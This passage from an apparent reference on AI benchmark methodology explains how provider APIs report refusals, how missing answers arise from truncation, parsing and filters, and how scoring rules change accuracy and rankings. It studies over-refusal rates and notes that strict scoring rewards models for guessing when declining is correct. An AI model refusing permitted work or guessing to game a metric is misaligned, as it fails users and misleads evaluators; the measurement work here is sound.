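| Google | `finishReason` gives a cause such as "SAFETY", or `promptFeedback` explains why the filter blocked the prompt | The reply has no content, or there is no reply at all |

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* presents the separate field as a way for programs to detect refusals. If the field is empty and nothing interrupted the reply, the output should match the schema.

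OpenAI's refusal field covers refusals for safety reasons, not cases where a model can't read a menu in an image. OpenAI's guide warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, so it may invent values when the input doesn't suit it. The guide recommends telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases, so the schema still needs a place for abstentions.

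Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three kinds of refusal. When a safety classifier stops a reply, `stop_reason` is "refusal". When the input fails a validation check, the API returns a 400 error. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A script that checks only `stop_reason` would miss this last kind, and if the schema has a free-text field, that refusal could appear inside a valid object.

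The schema itself can also trigger a refusal. According to Anthropic's documentation, a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal with the category `reasoning_extraction`, and developers should ask for a short explanation instead. The café schema's "reasoning" field might therefore raise a Claude model's refusal rate for reasons unrelated to the image.

Google's *GenerateContentResponse* lists reasons for blocking other than safety, including prohibited content and sensitive personal information. The latter could matter for benchmarks with photographed documents. When Google blocks a prompt, the response contains no candidate reply; when it blocks a reply, the response contains a candidate without content. In either case, a separate filter may have done the blocking instead of the model, so a refusal rate that includes these cases describes the service as a whole.

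### What a script that reads only the JSON records

Many evaluation scripts get the answer with a line like this:

```python
answer = json.loads(reply_text)["answer"]
```

The parsing line works for every reply that fits the schema. If OpenAI's interface returns a refusal and no JSON, the line raises an error because there is nothing to parse. With Anthropic, the text may be a refusal message or an unfinished object, and either one also causes an error. With Google, the script may fail earlier because there is no reply text to read.

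The providers' sample code is meant to show how schemas work, but an evaluator who copies it can end up recording refusals as technical faults. One sample in OpenAI's guide raises an error whenever the content is empty, without checking the refusal field, although other samples in the guide do check it. Google's guide passes the output text straight to a JSON parser.

If the script stores a blank after an error, the refusal becomes a missing answer with no recorded cause, and if it discards failed requests, the refusal disappears from the test. Lee's script excluded failed requests so that server faults wouldn't count against a model. This didn't affect Lee's results because no request failed, but the same rule could remove every refusal from a test of a commercial model.

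If the script retries after an error, the model may eventually answer, and the results will show no refusal. Anthropic also offers a fallback that sends a refused request to another Claude model. This is useful in a product, but in a benchmark it could credit one model with another's answer.

Anthropic returns classifier refusals with status code 200, which normally means success, and marks them as "succeeded" in batch results, so monitoring the error rate won't reliably reveal refusals. The script should check for a blocked prompt, a refusal and truncation before it parses the JSON, and save the status codes along with the text.

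These differences also affect comparisons of refusal rates between models. An open-weight model running under a local engine with an A-to-D enum has no separate refusal field, so its measured refusal rate is always zero. A commercial model with the same schema can still refuse through the provider's interface. If the evaluator counts those refusals, the commercial model will appear to refuse more often, even if both models would have refused equally often in free text.

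## Which missing answers are refusals?

The apology and the truncated reply in the café example may both reach the evaluator as blanks. If the evaluator counts every blank as a refusal, the published refusal rate will include technical faults, and the model may look far more cautious than it is.

### Eight causes and their traces

A missing answer can have at least eight causes. An evaluator can usually tell them apart by checking the log in this order:

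| Cause | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Failed request | An error code or a timeout, and no reply |
| Unreadable image | An image-loading error, or a prompt with no visual tokens |
| Provider filter | A status code for blocked content, often with no text |
| Truncation | A stop reason that gives the token limit, or an output exactly as long as the limit |
| Empty reply | A completed request with no text |
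| Unexpected format | A complete reply in which a reader or a second extractor finds an answer |
| Refusal on policy grounds | A complete reply that declines and mentions harm, privacy or a rule |
| Abstention | A complete reply that declines because the image or question holds too little information |

Only the last two are explicit refusals by the model. The order matters because an early fault can look like a later one. For example, a reply that ran out of tokens after "I'm sorry, the image is small, but the tallest bar is" looks like a refusal if you don't check the stop reason.

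The text of a reply doesn't always reveal why an answer is missing. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, tested models with the images withheld. Models in the GPT-5 family sometimes returned valid JSON with an empty answer list and a sentence explaining that the figure was missing. The error field was empty, so these were abstentions rather than faults, and they were justified. But a model could write the same sentence if a broken file path had kept the image out of an ordinary test. To rule that out, the evaluator needs a record of the images the software sent.

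Unexpected formats can produce many missing answers. In one task from *EHR-Bench* (2026), a text-only Chinese benchmark on recruitment, the scoring program could parse the JSON in only 298 of MiniMax-M3's 872 replies. A regular expression found exactly one verdict in every reply, and 70.1% of those verdicts matched the reference. Counting unparseable JSON as refusal would have given the model a 65.8% refusal rate, even though it gave a verdict every time.

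A model can also skip a question without saying so. *MathDoc* (2026) tests whether VLMs can extract questions from noisy images of maths exam papers and refuse the incomplete ones. Given a full page, a model may answer, explicitly refuse or skip each question, and the benchmark counts the three separately. Given one cropped question, it either answers or refuses. Models were much better at refusing incomplete questions when these were cropped, so at least some of the failures to refuse on full pages were probably questions they had overlooked.

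*GEB-Bench* (2026), which tests vision and text models on abstract structures, treats a failed request, one that never produced a final reply, as incomplete and lets the evaluator retry it. It counts refusals, exhausted token limits and unreadable replies as incorrect, so its accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. The benchmark's research package includes the replies, so outsiders can sort them into these categories.

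### How many blanks a token limit can produce

Verma measured the effect of truncation by changing only the token limit while Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems.

| Token limit | Replies that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
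| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With 8 tokens the model got one problem right, and with 1,024 tokens it got 1,229 right. Most of the increase came between 128 and 512 tokens, where a typical solution to these problems ends.

A truncated reply can still be scored as correct. With a 256-token limit, 40.8% of replies finished but 51.55% were scored as correct, so at least a tenth of all replies were truncated and still scored as correct. Some had presumably stated the answer before reaching the limit. In others, an intermediate number may have matched the reference by chance. The number of truncated replies therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much the limit lowered measured accuracy.

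Models that reason before answering are especially likely to reach a token limit before they give a final answer. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, every reply used all its tokens on reasoning and gave no final answer. Accuracy was still 8.4%, so the extractor must have picked some correct numbers out of the unfinished reasoning. An extractor that read only the text after the reasoning would have returned nothing. If the evaluator then counted blanks as refusals, the reported refusal rate would be 100%, although the model had not declined any of the school maths problems.

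The same thing can happen to a VLM that works through a chart step by step. Verma recommends raising the token limit on a separate sample of questions until truncation is close to zero and the score levels off. For reasoning models, evaluators should also log reasoning and answer tokens separately. Otherwise they can't tell whether an empty answer means the model stopped without answering or reached the token limit first.

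### Labels that combine refusals with failures

The text-only benchmark *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) is unusually explicit about treating blank replies as refusals. It tests whether language models can predict how people answer surveys. In one format, the model returns a JSON object with a probability for each option. The parser flags a reply as "invalid/refused" if it is empty, contains no valid option, fails to parse as JSON or gives probabilities that sum to zero or less.

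A refusal written as a sentence gets this flag, but so does a full set of probabilities with one misplaced comma. Some refusals may also go unflagged, because the parser for the single-answer format takes the first standalone capital letter that matches an option. It can therefore count the word "A" as an answer, as can the option-letter parsers described earlier. The benchmark reasonably uses the invalid rate to measure how often the output was unusable, but the rate doesn't measure how often models refused.

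Multimodal benchmarks can have a similar problem even when a judge reads the whole reply. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) gave 18 VLMs images of written instructions, half of them harmful and half harmless, and asked the models only to describe the image. On harmless images, its refusal label covers any reply that fails to complete the task, including partial answers and replies that follow the wrong instruction.

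Llama 4 Scout had a refusal rate of 12.7% on the harmless images, while no other model exceeded 1.9%. Ren and colleagues attribute the high rate in one place to the model following the text in the image instead of the prompt, and in another to difficulty reading the text. Under either explanation, the rate is not evidence that the model is overly cautious.

On harmful images, the refusal rate can include replies that describe the image and warn about its content. These "safe completions" count as ideal behaviour in the benchmark. Ren and colleagues therefore estimate over-refusal by subtracting the safe completion rate from the refusal rate. For GPT-5-Nano, subtracting 12.9% from 14.5% leaves 1.6%. For GPT-4.1, the figure only falls from 70.4% to 70.2%. By this estimate, safe completions make up most of GPT-5-Nano's refusal rate but very little of GPT-4.1's.

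*HealMed* (2026), a text-only medical benchmark in nine languages, uses a much narrower rule. It counts a reply as a refusal only when the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03%, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-4o's rate amounts to about 16 refusals in 3,600 replies, and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu.

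### Four classes of reply

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, separated refusals by their stated reason. They gave three VLMs 900 questions about 176 images from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that the image can't answer. An LLM judge, Qwen3.5, put each reply in one of four classes:

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| A, attempted answer | Gives or commits to an answer, even if it hedges or also contains refusal language |
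| R<sub>E</sub>, evidence-based refusal | Declines because the image is insufficient, the question is ambiguous or its premise is unsupported |
| R<sub>S</sub>, safety-based refusal | Declines because the request is supposedly harmful, illegal or otherwise not allowed |
| R<sub>G</sub>, generic refusal | Declines without clearly giving either kind of reason |

An evidence-based refusal is roughly what this reference calls an abstention. If y<sub>i</sub> is the class of reply i and N is the number of replies, the total refusal rate ρ and the evidence-based refusal rate e are

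$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq A] \qquad e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i = R_E]$$

With no added instruction, InternVL3-2B gave 775 attempted answers, 77 evidence-based refusals and 48 generic refusals. Its total refusal rate was therefore 13.9% (125/900), and its evidence-based refusal rate was 8.6% (77/900).

A third formula compares the same items under two conditions. If y′<sub>i</sub> is the class of reply i after the prompt changes, the share of replies that move from class u to class v is

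$$T_{u \to v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i = u \text{ and } y'_i = v]$$

Comparing responses item by item, as McNemar's test does, shows changes that cancel out in the totals. One added instruction lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but 57 answers became refusals and 71 refusals became answers.

### Replies that refuse and answer

The reply "I can't read the prices, but A is my best guess" contains both a refusal and an answer. An option-letter parser would record A, while a search for refusal phrases would record a refusal. If the evaluator takes the parse rate from the parser and the refusal rate from the search, the reply counts twice and the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

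Suresh and colleagues therefore had the judge separately flag mixed replies, whatever their main class. With the original models, between 0.8% and 9.1% of replies were mixed. Further training to encourage refusals made mixed replies much more common. After one such method, InternVL3-2B had a refusal rate of 99.7% when prompted to decline if the evidence was insufficient, but 30.8% of its replies were mixed.

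The judge's labels for that result also conflict with the definition of class A, which counts a reply that gives an answer along with refusal language as an attempted answer. The judge put only 3 of the 900 replies in that class but flagged 277 as mixed, so at least 274 replies counted as refusals despite containing a substantive attempt to answer. If those replies were counted as attempted answers, the refusal rate would be at most 69.2%. Suresh and colleagues allow a mixed reply to have either main class, and their main findings hold when they exclude mixed replies, but a reader who sees only the 99.7% refusal rate would badly misjudge how the model behaves.

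### How the instruction changes the rate

The next table shows the original models' total refusal rate under each instruction, with the evidence-based part in brackets.

| Instruction | Position | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.9% (8.6%) | 26.6% (18.7%) | 34.7% (24.4%) |
| Refuse if the image gives too little evidence | Before the question | 40.9% (31.7%) | 65.4% (55.2%) | 65.0% (55.8%) |
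| Refuse if the image gives too little evidence | After the question | 33.3% (26.3%) | 57.3% (49.4%) | 79.9% (71.2%) |
| Refuse unsafe requests, answer others normally | Before the question | 27.1% (16.0%) | 32.9% (19.3%) | 33.1% (23.2%) |
| Refuse unsafe requests, answer others normally | After the question | 24.2% (15.2%) | 26.8% (16.3%) | 32.3% (19.4%) |
| Refuse requests that should not be answered | Before the question | 55.3% (37.3%) | 57.4% (40.8%) | 56.2% (43.9%) |
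| Refuse requests that should not be answered | After the question | 47.0% (32.6%) | 45.0% (34.1%) | 62.0% (47.9%) |

How much the models differ in refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt. InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused almost equally often when the evidence instruction came before the question, but Qwen's refusal rate was 22.6 percentage points higher than InternVL's when it came after. Without an instruction, the model that refused most often did so two and a half times as often as the one that refused least. Placing the general instruction before the question brought all three models' refusal rates within about 2 percentage points of each other.

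These questions were all harmless, so the safety instruction didn't fit them. It still raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by 13.2 points when it came first, but only 1.3% of the replies gave safety as the reason. The rest of the increase was in evidence-based and generic refusals. A model's stated reason is useful for sorting replies, but it doesn't reliably identify what triggered the refusal.

Refusal rates also depend on the type of question. With no instruction, the models refused 28.2–71.3% of questions with a false premise but only 1.3–6.2% of subjective or philosophical ones. The same model could therefore have very different refusal rates on two benchmarks of "unanswerable" questions that mix these types differently.

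### Phrase lists, judges and human labels

The easiest way to detect refusals is to search each reply for a list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that", and count any match as a refusal. This method will miss "The prices are too blurred to read" and wrongly flag "I'm sorry about the delay. The answer is B."

*SAFECOT* (Ma, Zhou et al., 2025) trained VLMs to explain a risk before refusing, using either template explanations for each type of risk or explanations another model wrote for each image. It then scored the same models with both a phrase list and an LLM judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The test paired each of 300 neutral requests with one safe and one unsafe image. The table shows how often the models refused, with the figures for safe images calculated from the reported acceptance rates.

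| Model and training explanations | Unsafe images, judge | Unsafe images, phrase list | Safe images, judge | Safe images, phrase list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, templates | 51.7% | 60.7% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2, written per image | 66.3% | 35.0% | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, templates | 79.4% | 99.7% | 59.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, written per image | 46.8% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 21.0% |

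The two detectors rank the models differently. With explanations written for each image, Llama's refusal rate on unsafe requests was 19.5 points higher than Qwen's according to the judge, but 28.3 points lower according to the phrase list. The detectors also give opposite results on whether Llama refused unsafe requests more often with those explanations or with the templates.

Wording could explain part of this. The explanations in the training data often end with sentences such as "It's not safe to provide that information", which a list built around apologies might not include. But the columns aren't strictly comparable, because the judge's figure is the average probability it gave to the correct label, not the share of its decisions that were correct. A judge that gave the correct label a 70% probability for every reply would score 70%, even though all its decisions were right.

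Ma and colleagues' phrase list also classifies any reply without a listed phrase as an acceptance, so an empty or truncated reply would count as the model agreeing to help. If a model returns many blanks, this rule could give a refusal rate near 0%, while a rule that counts blanks as refusals could give one near 100% for the same log.

Using several judges provides a check on consistency. DUAL-Bench used Gemini 2.0 Flash, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B to judge each reply. For five randomly selected tested models, the judges' average Fleiss' kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, was 0.921. The judges agreed closely, but this doesn't show that they were accurate. All three used the same definitions, so they could all classify a misread image as a refusal, and the resulting refusal count would mislead anyone who wanted to measure caution.

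None of these comparisons measures a detector's errors against human labels, the natural standard. Ren and colleagues had five people evaluate 120 samples and found perfect agreement, so they considered more human labelling unnecessary. That result suggests the task is easy for people, but it doesn't show how often the judges were wrong. Suresh and colleagues report no error rate for their judge either, and Ma and colleagues report none for the judge or the phrase list.

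Even a small error rate matters when refusals are rare. If a detector found all 16 of GPT-4o's refusals in HealMed but also flagged 1% of the other 3,584 replies, it would report about 52 refusals, a rate of 1.4% instead of 0.44%. To measure such errors, people need to label samples of both flagged and unflagged replies, which should include truncated and mixed replies.

### When declining is correct

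Suppose a test has 100 readable menus and 100 blurred ones. One model declines to answer for 60 of the blurred menus, another declines for 60 of the readable ones, and a third leaves 60 answers blank because it hits the token limit. If blanks count as refusals, all three have a refusal rate of 30%, even though the first model's refusals are appropriate, the second's are overcautious, and the third hasn't refused anything.

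Benchmarks have rewarded correct refusals for some time. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built MM-UPD from MMBench, a general test of image understanding. They made multiple-choice questions unsolvable in three ways:

- They removed the correct option (820 questions).
- They replaced the options with a set that had nothing to do with the question (919 questions).
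- They paired the question with an unrelated image (356 questions).

"I cannot answer" counts as correct on the unsolvable questions. A model that always declined would therefore get all of them right, so the main metric, dual accuracy, pairs each unsolvable question with its solvable version. The model gets the point only if it answers the solvable question correctly and declines the unsolvable one.

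The table shows some of the results for questions with the correct option removed. The second column shows accuracy on only the solvable questions, when the prompt told the model to reply with a letter. The other columns show dual accuracy when the prompt gave no way to decline, when it had an extra option ("None of the above"), and when it told the model to choose that option if all the others were wrong.

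| Model | Solvable questions only | Dual, no way to decline | Dual, extra option | Dual, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1% | 43.5% | 55.9% | 67.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0% | 4.5% | 29.4% | 25.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 50.5% | 29.9% | 55.1% |
| CogVLM2-19B | 84.0% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 45.6% | 57.8% | 59.3% |

Four of these older models scored within 3 points of each other on solvable questions, but up to 50 points apart when they also had to decline unsolvable ones without being prompted to. CogVLM2 never earned the dual point until the prompt included an option for declining, and then scored about as well as many of the others. The extra option lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score, possibly because that prompt also told the model to reply with only a letter, which discourages it from objecting in its own words.

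Dual accuracy, however, credits some replies that aren't refusals. When the correct option was missing, Miyai and colleagues also accepted a reply that named it. If the café question had listed only coffee, juice and water, "Tea" would have counted as a success, even though the model had not declined to answer. To measure how often a model declines, an evaluator has to count those replies separately, and should report one refusal rate for answerable questions and another for unanswerable ones.

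## How does the treatment of missing answers change accuracy and rankings?

After sorting missing answers by cause, an evaluator still has to decide how to score them. Two evaluators with the same replies and extractor can rank the models differently if they choose different scoring rules. The choice hardly matters when nearly every reply contains an answer, but it can change a model's accuracy by several percentage points when a tenth of its answers are missing.

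### Five scoring policies

Suppose a test has N items with k options each. A model gets c items right and w wrong, and m answers are missing, so c + w + m = N.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Count missing answers as wrong (strict accuracy) | c / N |
| Exclude missing answers (answered-only accuracy) | c / (c + w) |
| Replace each missing answer with a random guess | (c + m/k) / N on average |
| Retry until an answer appears | (c + qm) / N, where q is the share of retried items that end up right |
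| Score abstention separately | c/N, w/N and m/N side by side, or a net score (c − λw) / N, where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer |

Replacing m missing answers with random guesses among k options adds m/(kN) to strict accuracy on average, where N is the total number of questions. With four options, that is 1.25 percentage points if 5% of the answers are missing and 4 points if 16% are. The gain varies from run to run, but an evaluator can avoid this variation by adding m/k to the number of right answers instead of drawing random guesses.

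Retrying usually requires sampling, because greedy decoding should return the same reply each time. In the blurred-menu example, retrying until the model gave a letter would have the same effect as the enum, raising accuracy from 20% to 50% and leaving no refusals. Some retries go to a different model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a leaderboard for text-only factual questions, has an entry for Claude Fable 5 labelled "Opus 4.8 Fallback", so some of the answers in that entry presumably came from Claude Opus 4.8.

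### Two models and 1,000 questions

In an invented example, two models each take a test of 1,000 four-option questions. Model A gets 700 right and 250 wrong, with 50 answers missing. Model B gets 690 right and 150 wrong, with 160 missing.

| Policy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Answered-only accuracy | 73.7% | 82.1% |
| Random fallback (expected) | 71.25% | 73.0% |
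| Net score with λ = 1 | 45.0 | 54.0 |

Model A leads only under strict accuracy. It has 10 more right answers than Model B, but Model B has 110 more missing ones. If both models get the same credit per missing answer, Model B takes the lead once that credit exceeds 10/110, or about 0.09 of a right answer. A random guess among four options is worth 0.25 on average, so giving that much credit would put Model B ahead.

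With ten options, a random guess has a 10% chance of being correct, and the expected scores are 70.5% and 70.6%. Randomness in the guesses typically changes the difference by about 0.4 percentage points, so either model could come first. Running the scoring script twice on the same replies might therefore produce two different rankings.

The models differ most in their number of wrong answers (250 for Model A and 150 for Model B), which strict accuracy doesn't show. Someone who acts on whatever the model answers should probably prefer Model B. Someone who needs an answer to every question and can check it afterwards might prefer Model A, although its 10-item lead is well within sampling error.

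### When missing answers are in the replies

Suppose the evaluator reads the replies recorded as missing answers and finds that some are explicit refusals and the rest contain an answer that the extractor failed to read.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusals | 45 | 40 |
| Unread replies | 5 | 120 |
| Refusal rate if every missing answer counts | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| True refusal rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |

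Counting every missing answer as a refusal makes Model B look more than three times as likely to refuse, although it actually refuses slightly less often.

The unread replies also leave strict accuracy uncertain. If u replies are unread, a perfect extractor would give a score between c/N, if all of them are wrong, and (c + u)/N, if all of them are right. The range is 70.0–70.5% for Model A and 69.0–81.0% for Model B. These ranges cover anything the unread replies might contain but ignore sampling error, so they are not confidence intervals.

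Model B's range contains all of Model A's, so the bounds alone don't settle the ranking. But even if all 5 of Model A's unread replies were right, Model B would need only 16 right answers among its 120 unread replies to lead, and guessing would produce about 30. If Model B's unread replies were right as often as its other replies, it would score about 79%. The evaluator could settle the ranking by reading the 125 unread replies.

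### Why excluding missing answers is biased

Answered-only accuracy is a fair estimate of accuracy on the whole test only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it skipped. Let s be the share of missing answers, r the accuracy on answered items, and q the accuracy the model would have had on the skipped items. Answered-only accuracy is then too high by

$$s(r - q)$$

If Model B could only have guessed on its missing items, the error would be 0.16 × (82.1 − 25), or 9.1 points. If the missing answers all came from formatting faults on questions of ordinary difficulty, r and q would be about equal, and excluding them would cause little error.

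*JMed48k* provides a rare measurement of q. The benchmark asked models the same 2,579 exam questions with and without their images, to find out how much the images helped. Without images, GPT-5 declined 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%. The benchmark reports the gain from images under three policies:

| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | +22.9 points | +23.1 points |
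| Exclude the refused questions | +17.0 points | +12.2 points |
| Replace with measured guessing accuracy | +20.1 points | +18.1 points |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini seem to benefit about equally from images if refusals count as wrong, but GPT-5 benefits more under the other two policies. The choice of policy changes GPT-5 mini's result by almost 11 points.

The last row comes from a forced-guess control, in which the researchers asked 746 of the refused questions again and told the models to give their best guess even without the figure. GPT-5 answered 250 of its 260 questions and got 25.0% right, while GPT-5 mini answered 475 of its 486 and got 24.5% right. Random guessing would score about 20%. A later update to the parser raised the number of refusals to 289 for GPT-5 and 524 for GPT-5 mini, so the refusal count also depended partly on the parser.

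The two models were right on about 64% and 62% of the questions they answered without images, according to a calculation from the benchmark's published results. They had therefore mostly skipped questions they couldn't answer. Excluding the skipped questions would overstate their accuracy without images by about 4 and 8 points, according to the formula above.

*JMed48k* recommends both alternatives over the strict figure for measuring how much the models use images. The case for the guessing-based figure is stronger, because excluding the refused questions discards those on which images helped GPT-5 most. The reported gains imply that GPT-5 got about 70% of the refused questions right when it could see the images. The images raised its accuracy by about 45 points on those questions, compared with 17 on the rest.

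The correction covers only the two GPT-5 models. Gemma 4 31B also often declined to answer when images were missing, but *JMed48k* didn't estimate its refusal rate over the full set of questions.

Comparing two models only on questions that both answered ensures that they are scored on the same questions, but those questions may not represent the whole test. Hallmen and colleagues did something similar when they kept only images with readable replies.

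### Why counting missing answers as wrong rewards guessing

For its main results, *JMed48k* counts refusals, unreadable replies, failed requests and lost results as wrong, so that every model's score has the same denominator and no model can raise its accuracy by declining hard questions. Under answered-only scoring, a model could get 100% by answering one question correctly and declining the rest. *JMed48k* adds that a licensing exam tests whether answers are correct, not whether a candidate knows when to abstain.

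These are good reasons to count refusals as wrong on an exam. They are weaker reasons to count failed requests as wrong, because the provider's servers may have caused the failure rather than the model.

The policy also rewards guessing. A wrong guess scores no worse than a refusal, so a developer could raise Model A's strict accuracy by about 1.1 points by training it to guess instead of refusing. In *JMed48k*, for example, 185 questions have images as their answer options. Without the images, a model can do no better than chance (20.4%). GPT-5 mini scored 8.1% and Gemma 4 31B 6.5%, largely because they declined to answer. Picking letters at random would have more than doubled their scores, even though declining was the right response.

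Liu, Zhang and Xiao (April 2026) also count unparsed replies as incorrect, without giving a reason. Their paper, *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, uses IKEA-Bench to test whether VLMs can match furniture diagrams to video of people assembling the furniture. They ran 17 open-weight models on 1,623 questions under three conditions and report an overall parse rate of 94.1%.

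That parse rate conflicts with the paper's breakdown by model, in which 14 of the 17 models had a parse rate of 100% and the lowest rate was 95.0%. The average should therefore be at least 99.5%. The reported average implies about 4,900 missing answers, while the breakdown implies fewer than 400.

The discrepancy affects how to interpret one of the main findings, that adding text descriptions to the diagrams lowered accuracy at recognising the current assembly step by an average of 3.1 points. Parsing failures could account for much of that drop if 5.9% of the answers were missing and most of those came from prompts with added text, but for little of it if fewer than 0.5% were missing. Random guesses in place of the missing answers would have added about 2 points to the average score at the higher rate and less than 0.2 at the lower.

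### A random guess or the last sentence

*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026), a text-only study of bias in multiple-choice tests, describes picking a random option as the standard fallback for a missing answer. The practice is common but not universal. As the section on extraction rules showed, one MMMU-style parser guesses at random, while another returns an answer that can't match any option.

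Their own method picks an option at random only if the model produced no answer at all, which happened once in all the runs on MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam with ten options per question. The method replaces the option letters with dashes and tells the model to repeat the wording of its chosen option. The extractor looks for "answer is", then "Answer:", then the exact text of an option, and takes the last sentence of the reply if it finds none of these. A small language model then selects the option closest in meaning to the extracted text.

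Nowak and colleagues chose the last sentence because it may still contain information about the model's answer. The extractor had to use it for less than 4% of replies from most of the 13 models, but for 17.1% of replies from one DeepSeek model. Those replies mainly had formatting problems, such as missing spaces, so many probably did contain an answer. Random guesses for those replies would have added only 1.7 points on average, however many of the original answers were right.

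However, the method also assigns an option to a refusal. If the last sentence is "I cannot tell which option is right", the software still picks the option closest in meaning. Unlike a random guess, this similarity match has no known chance of being right. It also leaves almost no missing answers from which to estimate a refusal rate.

### How large a penalty discourages guessing?

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. A model that has probability p of being right expects p − λ(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if

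$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With four options, a penalty of 1/3 makes the threshold a 25% chance of being right, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

The random fallback turns out to be equivalent to that last penalty. Substituting w = N − c − m gives

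$$\frac{c - \frac{w}{k-1}}{N} = \frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{c + m/k}{N} - \frac{1}{k-1}$$

The right-hand side is the expected random-fallback score, stretched and shifted by constants, so the two policies always rank models in the same order if every question has k options. Models A and B score 61.7 and 64.0 with the penalty, and 71.25% and 73.0% with the fallback. This equivalence is a better argument for random fallback than any claim that the guesses represent the model's intended answers.

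*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer. The benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 text-only factual questions. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, so the model can take the penalty into account. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions.

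A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch, because most of them gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider such behaviour rare, since no model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

### A hallucination rate depends on what counts as an attempt

AA-Omniscience also reports a "hallucination rate". If i is the number of incorrect answers, p now stands for the number of partially correct answers and a is the number of abstentions, the rate is

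$$\frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions the model did not get right. At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5's rate means that it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly (0.81 × 61%), not that 81% of its answers were false.

A model can have a low rate because it often doesn't answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the best net score and Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy. A model that returned only empty replies would presumably have a rate of 0%, because the grader would have no answers to mark as incorrect.

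The top model also depended on the metric in early November 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%). Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy.

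Claude Fable 5.1's net score was 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore have led Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for each wrong answer had been below about 0.5. The choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies by use.

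The table shows how much unread replies could distort this metric. It gives the hallucination rates of Models A and B when the evaluator treats unread replies as abstentions and when a better extractor reads them.

| Unread replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as abstentions | 83.3% | 48.4% |
| Read, and all right | 84.7% | 78.9% |
| Read, and all wrong | 85.0% | 87.1% |

Model B's apparent 35-point advantage mostly or entirely disappears once its replies are readable. Its rate rises even if all 120 recovered answers are right, because its 150 wrong answers are then divided by a smaller denominator. AA-Omniscience is less prone to this problem than a benchmark that extracts answers with a fixed pattern, because its grader reads free text, but its results still depend on how the grader distinguishes abstentions from attempts.

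The hallucination rate also affects a widely used ranking. In the Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience's accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, correctly reading Model B's 120 right answers would add 1.2 points to its index score for accuracy and subtract 1.5 for non-hallucination, a net loss of 0.3 points.

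## What must be held fixed and reported to compare models fairly?

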